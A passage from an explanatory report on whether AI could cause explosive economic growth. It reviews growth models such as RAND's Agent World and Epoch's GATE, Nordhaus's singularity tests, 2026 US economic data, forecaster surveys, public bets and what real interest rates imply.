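| Agent World, median run | 4.6 percent | 15 years |
| Agent World, mean of all runs | 5.8 percent | 12 years |

On average, the Agent World economy in 2045 is 3.7 times as large as the economy without AI, but the median growth rates imply a ratio of only about 1.7, because a few extreme runs pull up the mean. Agent World grows more than 10 percentage points a year faster than Tool World in some runs, and more slowly than Tool World in about 2 percent of all runs.

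These results may seem low for a world in which AI can do any job, especially since several assumptions favour fast growth. In the model, AI and human workers are perfect substitutes, so no weak links remain. The transition causes no disruption, and AI systems are safe. The research equation also favours fast growth, because it sets 1−φ to 0.55, while Jones estimates about 3 for the US economy.

The main limit on growth is the number of AI workers. Sytsma found that two parameters explained most of the variation between runs. One is how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support, which varies by a factor of 1,000. The other is the share of GDP spent on new computing hardware, which ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent. If computers are scarce or AI workers need a lot of computing power, even AI that perfectly substitutes for human labour adds little to output.

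The effect of AI researchers on growth is also far from proportional to their share of the research workforce. Growth rises only slightly when that share is 10 to 50 percent, but when it is above 90 percent, Agent World grows at least 15 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. An average over 20 years can therefore hide very fast growth near the end. But nobody has measured the parameters that determine whether an economy reaches that stage, and Sytsma classes several of them as highly speculative or pure speculation. The distribution of results reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs and is not a forecast.

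### Epoch's GATE model

The research organisation Epoch AI built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, in which investors choose how much to spend on AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks, which is fast enough to double output in less than four years. In the model, growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

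GATE includes weak links. Its main setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, and Potlogea and Ho found that much stricter bottlenecks usually failed to prevent a large acceleration. They also tried three changes meant to slow growth:

- AI developers capture only part of the value they create, so they invest less.
- Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks.
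- Workers can't move from automated tasks to the remaining ones.

With all three changes, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, enough to double output in about six years. Growth becomes explosive, meaning above 30 percent a year, around full automation.

The model's near-term predictions are poor. Its main version predicts 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely, while the IMF forecasts 3.4 percent. In the same version, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of GWP, which is 50 times the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. The first two changes together lower the optimal investment only to about 15 percent of GWP.

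Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for this discrepancy, including expected regulation, uncertainty about robots and conformism among investors. They accept that the model may omit something investors can see, but still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The result is stronger evidence that the model leaves out important costs or delays. An economy can't move a quarter of its output into chips and data centres within a year, however profitable they would be, because the factories needed to make that many chips don't exist yet.

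Sceptics object that GATE doesn't explicitly model the slow spread of technology or the robots needed for manual work, and that it ignores market power. Some AI researchers call it too conservative because it leaves out a software intelligence explosion and general growth in TFP. Potlogea and Ho find it reassuring that the criticism comes from both sides, but errors in opposite directions need not cancel out. They are right to draw the more modest conclusion that the results are hard to reconcile with near-certainty either that explosive growth is impossible or that it will happen.

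### Davidson's probability

Davidson's 2021 report uses growth models to estimate how likely explosive growth is by 2100, rather than to project a path for GDP. A summary from Open Philanthropy, the funder of the work, puts the chance that AI drives GWP growth above 30 percent a year this century at 10 percent or more. This combines two judgements:

1. There is more than a 30 percent chance that people develop human-level AI early enough for growth to reach that rate by 2100.
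2. If they do, there is more than a one in three chance that explosive growth follows.

In 2021, Davidson also gave at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only about every 50 years, or growing 1.4 percent a year. He therefore thought both a marked slowdown and explosive growth were serious possibilities.

The estimate for the arrival of human-level AI is out of date. One of the methods behind it gave only about a 20 percent chance by 2100, which looks far too low given progress since then. Raising the chance of timely arrival to 90 percent, without changing the estimated chance that explosive growth would follow, would raise the combined figure to at least 30 percent. Better AI is much weaker evidence on whether explosive growth would follow, because that depends on investment, bottlenecks and the other obstacles already discussed.

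### Why the models disagree

The table compares the main assumptions. "Adoption" means how much of the work AI can do people actually give it.

| Model and case | Work within AI's reach | Adoption | Substitution between tasks | Investment | Automated research | Growth (percent a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario, 2030 | 20 percent of tasks | 20 percent | Elasticity of 0.5 | Rises with the return to capital | Tiny effect | 2.4 | 29 |
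| Extreme scenario, 2030 | 50 percent of tasks | 60 percent | Elasticity of 0.5 | Rises with the return to capital | Small effect | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| RAND's Agent World, median to 2045 | All tasks | No delay | AI and people are perfect substitutes | 0.3–10 percent of GDP on computing | AI can replace researchers | 4.6 | 15 |
| GATE with three slowing changes | 40 percent of tasks | No explicit delay | Elasticity of about 0.6 | Chosen by cautious investors | Improves AI, but not general TFP | 12 | 6 |
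| GATE, main version | 30 percent of tasks | No explicit delay | Elasticity of about 0.6 | 24 percent of GWP on AI in the first year | Improves AI, but not general TFP | Over 20 | Under 4 |

RAND's model makes the most optimistic assumption about substitution and yet has a much lower median growth rate than GATE, so substitution alone can't explain the differences. GATE's investors spend heavily on AI immediately, whereas even the highest level of spending on computers in RAND's model is less than half of GATE's, relative to output. RAND's figure also averages growth over two decades, including the years before AI workers become numerous.

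The speed of automation affects growth as much as its final level does. Suppose an economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and AI eventually makes GDP 50 percent larger than it would have been. If that gain takes five years to arrive, growth during that period is 10.1 percent a year and the doubling time is seven years. If it takes 25 years, growth is 3.6 percent a year and the doubling time is 19 years.

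This helps explain why growth barely accelerates in Jones and Tonetti's slow case, and why the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years does so only when software research is assumed to be fully automated. The fast results depend on rapid automation, and most of the models assume its pace instead of explaining it.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looks for early signs of a singularity in economic data. He defines a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which doubles output in under four years. This definition doesn't require output to become infinite at a finite date.

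In the underlying model, computers and software improve rapidly and easily replace labour (the elasticity of substitution is above one). They gradually take over production, so capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is 1.25 and capital improves by 10 percent a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year around the time capital's share passes 80 percent.

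If the economy were on such a path, several data series should already show signs of it. The results below come from the working-paper version, whose US data end between 2012 and 2015.

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | The elasticity was close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
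| Capital's share of income rises | It had risen by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80 percent was about a century away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Computers, software and other information capital become a larger share of all capital | Their share had risen, though that of computers and related equipment had recently fallen | Positive, but more than a century away |
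| Poor statistics hide fast productivity growth | Industries outside information technology showed no broad surge | Negative |

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods with rapidly falling prices, which would raise overall growth. But across 89 categories of US consumer spending, the share going to goods whose prices fell fastest shrank slightly, as in Baumol's cost disease. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was an exception, as its share rose while its prices fell.

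The tests are good evidence that no acceleration was under way by the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about the timing of a future one, because extending past trends in a straight line assumes that AI won't change them. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital's share rises by 15 percentage points in about four years, roughly eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus extended. Growth then exceeds 15 percent with capital's share at only 55 percent, so anyone waiting for that share to approach 80 percent would notice the acceleration too late.

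### What the 2026 data show

Official US data for the third quarter of 2026 look stronger than the data Nordhaus used. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualised growth at 3.4 percent. The government raised the figure to 4.3 percent in November, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The productivity figures, from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and the investment figures, from Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), predate the GDP revision.

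| US series | Growth (percent a year) | Doubling time if it continued (years) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, second quarter of 2026 | 2.2 | 32 |
| GDP, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3 | 16 |
| Output per hour, third quarter of 2026 | 3.6 | 20 |
| Output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 | 33 |
| Output per hour, 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 47 |
| Output per hour, since late 2019 | 2.2 | 32 |
| Business investment, third quarter of 2026 | 12.7 | 6 |
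| Investment in information processing equipment, third quarter of 2026 | 37.4 | 2.2 |

A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, since US growth fell from about 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2 percent in the fourth. Comparing business cycles is more informative and does show faster productivity growth. Yet 2.2 percent is close to the rate at which US income per person has grown for 150 years. Productivity has recovered from a weak period, but that is not evidence of ever-faster growth. The annual increase of 2.1 percent, also reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is not a sign of a further speed-up within the current cycle.

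Income shares have moved in the direction Nordhaus's model predicts. Labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector was 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47 percent includes depreciation and business owners' income as well as returns to machines. If this non-labour share kept rising at the pace Nordhaus extrapolated, it would reach 80 percent in the late 2090s. The falling labour share is therefore consistent with slow automation, but also with other causes, such as higher profit margins.

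Investment has changed the most. Nordhaus found that computers and related equipment were a shrinking share of the capital stock, and spending on information processing equipment is now growing fast enough to reverse that. But one quarter of rapid investment doesn't establish a lasting rise in capital relative to output, and rapid investment in AI shows only that companies expect AI to be valuable.

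### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Building a data centre adds to GDP as investment as soon as the work takes place, even if nobody ever uses the computers. Using AI raises GDP only when it helps people or machines produce more. In the growth models, only the use of AI can provide lasting productivity gains.

Construction also stops adding to growth when spending levels off. Suppose spending on data centres rises from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, and half of the extra money buys imported equipment. Ignoring any effect on other spending, this adds half a percentage point to growth that year. If spending then stays at 2 percent of GDP, it adds nothing further to the growth rate. To keep adding to it, spending would have to keep rising as a share of GDP.

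*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that imports of computer chips and other AI-related goods offset some of the growth from AI investment in the third quarter. Data centres also squeezed out home building, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent. Boston 25 News attributes the fall in housing to high mortgage rates. The two explanations are compatible if, as Furman argues, the data centre boom raises interest rates. Consumer spending, which makes up about two thirds of US GDP, grew at a rate of 3.8 percent. That accounts for about 2.5 percentage points of growth before subtracting imports, so the AI boom was far from the only source of the quarter's growth.

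The effect of using AI is harder to isolate. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for about 10 percent of that work. With their savings of 0.30 to 0.45, the formula gives a total TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent. Their approximation for output per worker, which also counts the extra capital that automation attracts, gives a gain of roughly 0.6 to 1.3 percent. By comparison, the rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent has made output per hour nearly 5 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

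On these estimates, AI use explains at most about a quarter of the improvement. The timing also suggests a limited role for AI, because the current cycle began in late 2019, about three years before ChatGPT appeared. However, the 14 percent estimate is conservative because it counts AI-assisted tasks at half weight, leaves out tasks with little AI use, and relies on data from late 2025. AI may therefore explain more of the most recent productivity growth than of the improvement since 2019.

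Current data can't show which of Anthropic's scenarios the economy is following, because the scenarios start from the same estimates for 2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. The model also leaves out the demand created by building data centres, so GDP growth of 4.3 percent in one quarter doesn't show that the economy is following the substantial scenario. Faster growth in output per hour across the industries that use AI would be much better evidence, if it continued after data centre spending levelled off. TFP growth reaches 7.3 percent a year by 2030 in the extreme scenario, compared with 1.2 percent in the modest one, and a building boom could not explain a difference anywhere near that large.

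## What do economists, forecasters and bettors expect?

The typical economist expects the US economy to grow by about 2.5 percent a year until mid-century, a rate that doubles it every 28 years. If AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030, the typical forecast for the late 2040s rises to 3.5 percent among economists and 5.3 percent among people who work on AI. Some prominent people in the AI industry talk of growth of 10 or 30 percent, or of repeated doublings. In August 2026, five people bet $300,000 on whether US income per person will grow by 15 percent in a single year by 2033.

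### A survey of 560 people

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The project brought together the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

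Respondents first forecast growth given everything they believed, then under three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

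An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters put rapid progress at 13 percent and the public at 18 percent.

The table gives median forecasts of average annual US growth. Like the paper, it groups AI company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts".

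| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | Doubling time at the last rate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 20 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 13 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 18 |
| Public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 16 |

A forecast of 2.5 percent is slightly optimistic compared with official forecasts. Eight of nine government and private forecasts for the late 2020s lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

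The rapid-progress forecasts are more surprising because they describe growth about 15 to 20 years after machines can do most work as cheaply as people. To explain their forecasts, economists mainly cited slow adoption, along with ageing, trade conflicts and shortages of energy and chips. They also expected 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 in this scenario, compared with 62 percent now. They evidently think people will keep doing much of the work long after machines could do it. This view is close to Jones and Tonetti's weak-links view and very far from Epoch's GATE model, where growth passes 30 percent once AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

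Respondents were much less certain about growth in the rapid scenario than about future growth in general. The median economist gave a one in ten chance that growth in 2045–2049 would exceed 7 percent if AI progress was rapid. The median AI expert gave the same chance that it would exceed 9.3 percent.

Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey, and just two of the economists came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and region, which changed the results little, but these weights can't correct for differences in interest in AI. They also suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

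### Do economists disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts.

| Source of variation | Share of variance (percent) |
|---|---|
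| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given a level of AI progress | 78.7 |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, given a level of AI progress | 16.1 |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9 |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3 |

Disagreement about economics was therefore roughly 50 times as large as disagreement about AI. The result for 2045–2049 is similar.

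The share for AI progress is small partly because these economists think AI matters little for growth. For an economist who expects growth of 3.3 percent with rapid progress and 2.4 percent without it, raising the chance of rapid progress from 7 to 20 percent, roughly the gap between the bottom and top quarters of the sample, adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the forecast. For someone who expects 30 percent growth with rapid progress, the same change adds 3.6 points. So the result describes disagreement among economists well, but Cunningham could still be right about people who think advanced AI would transform growth.

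Respondents may also have pictured different AI systems under the same label, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

### Later surveys in 2026

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In February 2026, panel members considered rapid progress more likely than respondents to the economic survey had, but made similar economic forecasts.

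The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, between April and May, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, a 24 percent chance that it would be comparable to agriculture's, and an 11 percent chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations since the previous summer. Farming multiplied the growth rate many times, so anyone who took the comparison with agriculture literally should give very fast growth a substantial chance.

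Explicit growth forecasts have stayed much lower. In June and July, panel members forecast growth in advanced economies as a whole. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median expert forecast of 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one in ten chance of at least 10 percent. Growth in these economies has averaged about 2 percent a year for two decades; at 5 percent, an economy doubles in 14 years. For emerging and developing economies, the median was close to 6 percent, about as fast as they grew in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

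Surveys that don't ask for numbers are harder to interpret. The Kent Clark Center asked prominent economists whether AI would bring a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe within ten years. One economist could take "substantial" to mean half a percentage point and another ten points. In a survey of nearly 11,000 people by Anthropic, the average respondent expected a significant boost to growth and substantial disruption for workers in exposed fields, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026).

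### How reliable are the forecasters?

Superforecasters earned the name by predicting world events well, mostly in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their record is good evidence that they can weigh precedents over short periods, but it is little guide to how well they can forecast growth in 2050 after an unprecedented change.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have been too cautious. METR measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80 percent success. The record was 1.5 hours when the April survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. By 8 May, METR had measured 3.1 hours.

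Economists also miss ordinary changes in growth. The Business Times' *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter* (2026) reports that economists surveyed by Bloomberg in mid-August, halfway through the quarter, expected annualised growth of 2.5 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's first estimate was 3.4 percent. The economists expected between 2 and 2.2 percent in every later quarter to the end of 2027. *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资越过峰值* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that large banks now forecast growth of 1.9 to 2.5 percent for 2027, partly because they think AI investment is past its fastest growth.

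These errors don't show that explosive growth is coming. Predictions of a break from the trend have failed too, including Hanson's projection that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. Forecasts that stay near the trend are right in most years but miss the turning points, so their accuracy is weak evidence about whether one is near.

The scenario forecasts have two further problems. If AI progress turns out to be slow or moderate, nobody will learn how good the rapid-progress forecasts were. The forecasts also don't isolate the effect of rapid progress, because a world with rapid AI progress might also have calmer politics and more investment, which would raise growth anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* draws this distinction between conditional forecasts and causal estimates in general.

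Even the 14 percent chance of rapid progress is an indirect estimate, because respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its report on an earlier survey, after critics objected to how it presented answers to this kind of question.

### What people at AI companies say

Moll and Imas collected the statements below by Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Douglas. Clark's comes from Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*.

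| Person | Date | Statement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | June 2024 | The decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond" | 2.6 years or less |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | February 2026 | AI could push growth to something like 10–15 percent a year (paraphrase) | 5–7 years |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | August 2026 | Advised "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s" | Not stated |
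| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | October 2026 | US GDP "could reach $44 trillion by 2030" if AI spreads through the economy in the coming year | About 4.5 years by 2030 |

Moll and Imas interpret Douglas's post, which Elon Musk endorsed, as a prediction of 100 percent growth a year, but the quoted words are vaguer. Two doublings during the 2030s would require average growth of about 15 percent a year, five would require about 41 percent, and ten would require 100 percent.

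Clark was describing Anthropic's extreme scenario, to which the company attaches no probability. He said at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that the figure "sounds very outlandish, I know", according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). A month earlier, he had told the US broadcaster NPR that AI would become very good but enter the economy "more slowly", Michigan Public reported.

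None of these statements gives a probability, and most of them say only what "could" happen. Growth of 2 percent in 2035 wouldn't strictly contradict them, so nobody can score them as forecasts. The people who made them also have reasons to sound optimistic, because AI companies need investors who expect enormous returns. People inside the companies see new systems before anyone else, which should help them predict what AI will be able to do, but it helps them much less in predicting how hospitals, builders and governments will use it.

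Famous statements are also unrepresentative, since a prediction of 3 percent growth rarely attracts attention. AI company staff and policy researchers who filled in the long survey gave far lower forecasts, even assuming rapid progress. However, that sample included only 27 company staff and may have missed the people with the most extreme views.

### The August 2026 bet

On 14 August 2026, Moll used the social network X to propose a bet on fast economic growth, and the parties agreed terms over the next two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll 2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Growth at that rate would double income per person in five years, but the bet requires only one such year.

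| Fast-growth side | Stake | Opponent | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side risks $1 to win $4. If p is the probability of fast growth, its expected profit per dollar risked is 4p − (1 − p), which is zero when p is 20 percent. So MacAskill's side probably puts the chance above 20 percent and Moll's side probably puts it below, but we can't infer from the bet how far above or below. MacAskill could make this bet while thinking that fast growth is unlikely.

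The bet's terms compare each quarter with the highest level reached up to a year earlier, so the fast-growth side can't win just because an economy puts idle workers and factories back to work after a slump. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth also excludes such rebounds.

Growth could be very fast and still miss the threshold. If growth rose to 12 percent and stayed there, income would double every six years, yet Moll's side would win. Growth in Amodei's range of 10 to 15 percent would also be too slow, except at the very top of the range. Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which GDP grows by 16.6 percent in the year to the start of 2030, would just meet the threshold if the population grew by less than 1 percent.

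Betting money discourages careless claims, but five people negotiated the 20 percent figure, so it doesn't represent the average view of a large market. The figure is also distorted because an extra dollar is worth less to people who have become much richer. If everyone's income has risen by half when the fast-growth side collects, and an extra dollar is then worth two thirds as much to them, the break-even probability rises to 27 percent. The terms adjust the stakes for inflation, but that doesn't correct this distortion. It may matter less for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) called the disagreement genuine and sided with Moll.

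### Earlier bets on world output

The economist Bryan Caplan has published the terms of three older bets on GWP. *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of two, one between the AI researcher Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, and the other between Barnett and Caplan. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of the third, between Caplan and Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

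| Bet | Barnett or Karnofsky wins if | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Sanders | GWP or world energy use exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000 | 20 percent |
| Barnett and Caplan | GWP exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | $500 against $2,000 | 20 percent |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | GWP is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17 percent |

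Barnett's bets require the whole world to grow twice as fast as the August bet does, but they allow nine more years. They also account better for the falling value of money. The loser pays whatever US shares bought in July 2023 are later worth, because, as Caplan explains, $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett were right.

Karnofsky wins the bet if world output quadruples in 20 years or if a catastrophe halves it, so the 17 percent covers both outcomes and doesn't give a probability for either one alone. Quadrupling in 20 years requires average growth of only 7.2 percent a year, or a doubling every ten years, which falls well short of explosive growth.

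### What interest rates suggest

Investors in long-term bonds have far more money at stake than any of these bettors. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that expectations of advanced AI should raise long-term real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. People have less reason to save now if they expect to become much richer or to die in a catastrophe, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders.

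The standard model of saving makes this precise. Suppose someone lends one unit of consumption for T years at a real rate r. The value of an extra unit falls with consumption c, as c^(−κ). Let q be the person's impatience and m the yearly risk of death from a catastrophe. Lending is just worthwhile when the value given up equals the value expected in return:

c0^(−κ) = e^((r − q − m)·T)·cT^(−κ)

If consumption grows at a rate g, this becomes

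r = q + m + κ·g

If impatience is 1 percent, κ is one, consumption grows 2 percent a year and there is no catastrophe risk, the real rate is 3 percent. The table applies the same model to a ten-year loan. A "boom" means that consumption grows 2 percent a year for five more years, then 15 percent a year for the next five.

| What investors expect over ten years | Real interest rate (percent a year) |
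|---|---|
| Steady 2 percent growth | 3.0 |
| A 5 percent chance of a boom | 3.2 |
| A 20 percent chance of a boom | 4.0 |
| A certain boom | 9.5 |
| A 20 percent chance of human extinction, otherwise steady growth | 5.2 |

US mortgage rates were close to 7 percent in early December 2026, according to 凤凰网, which also reports forecasts of roughly 2.5 percent inflation in late 2027. The real mortgage rate is therefore about 4.4 percent. Safe government bonds pay less, because mortgage lenders also charge for the risk of default and early repayment. Real rates are thus far below what the model would predict if investors were confident of a boom within five years. Investors could still believe a boom has a 5 or even a 20 percent chance, because a difference of one percentage point in rates is well within the model's error.

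Interest rates also move for many reasons unrelated to expectations of an AI boom. In August, economists in Bloomberg's survey expected the Federal Reserve to leave rates unchanged until July 2027. By December, most economists expected two or three increases within four months, because inflation remained too high. The Business Times also mentions the Iran war, which threatened to push up oil prices. Government borrowing and the data-centre boom also affect rates, and the boom raises demand for loans today whether or not AI later delivers faster growth.

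Other forces could hide an expected boom by pushing interest rates down. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, even if they expect the economy to grow quickly. Uncertainty also makes people willing to accept a lower return on safe bonds.

Bond prices reflect the views of well-informed investors only if those investors can profit by acting on them. Someone who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds and profit once other investors come to expect the same, even before the boom begins. But the bet can lose money for years before then, and a correct bet on extinction makes money only if bond prices move before the extinction happens. Interest rates are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect a boom soon than that they don't expect a catastrophe.
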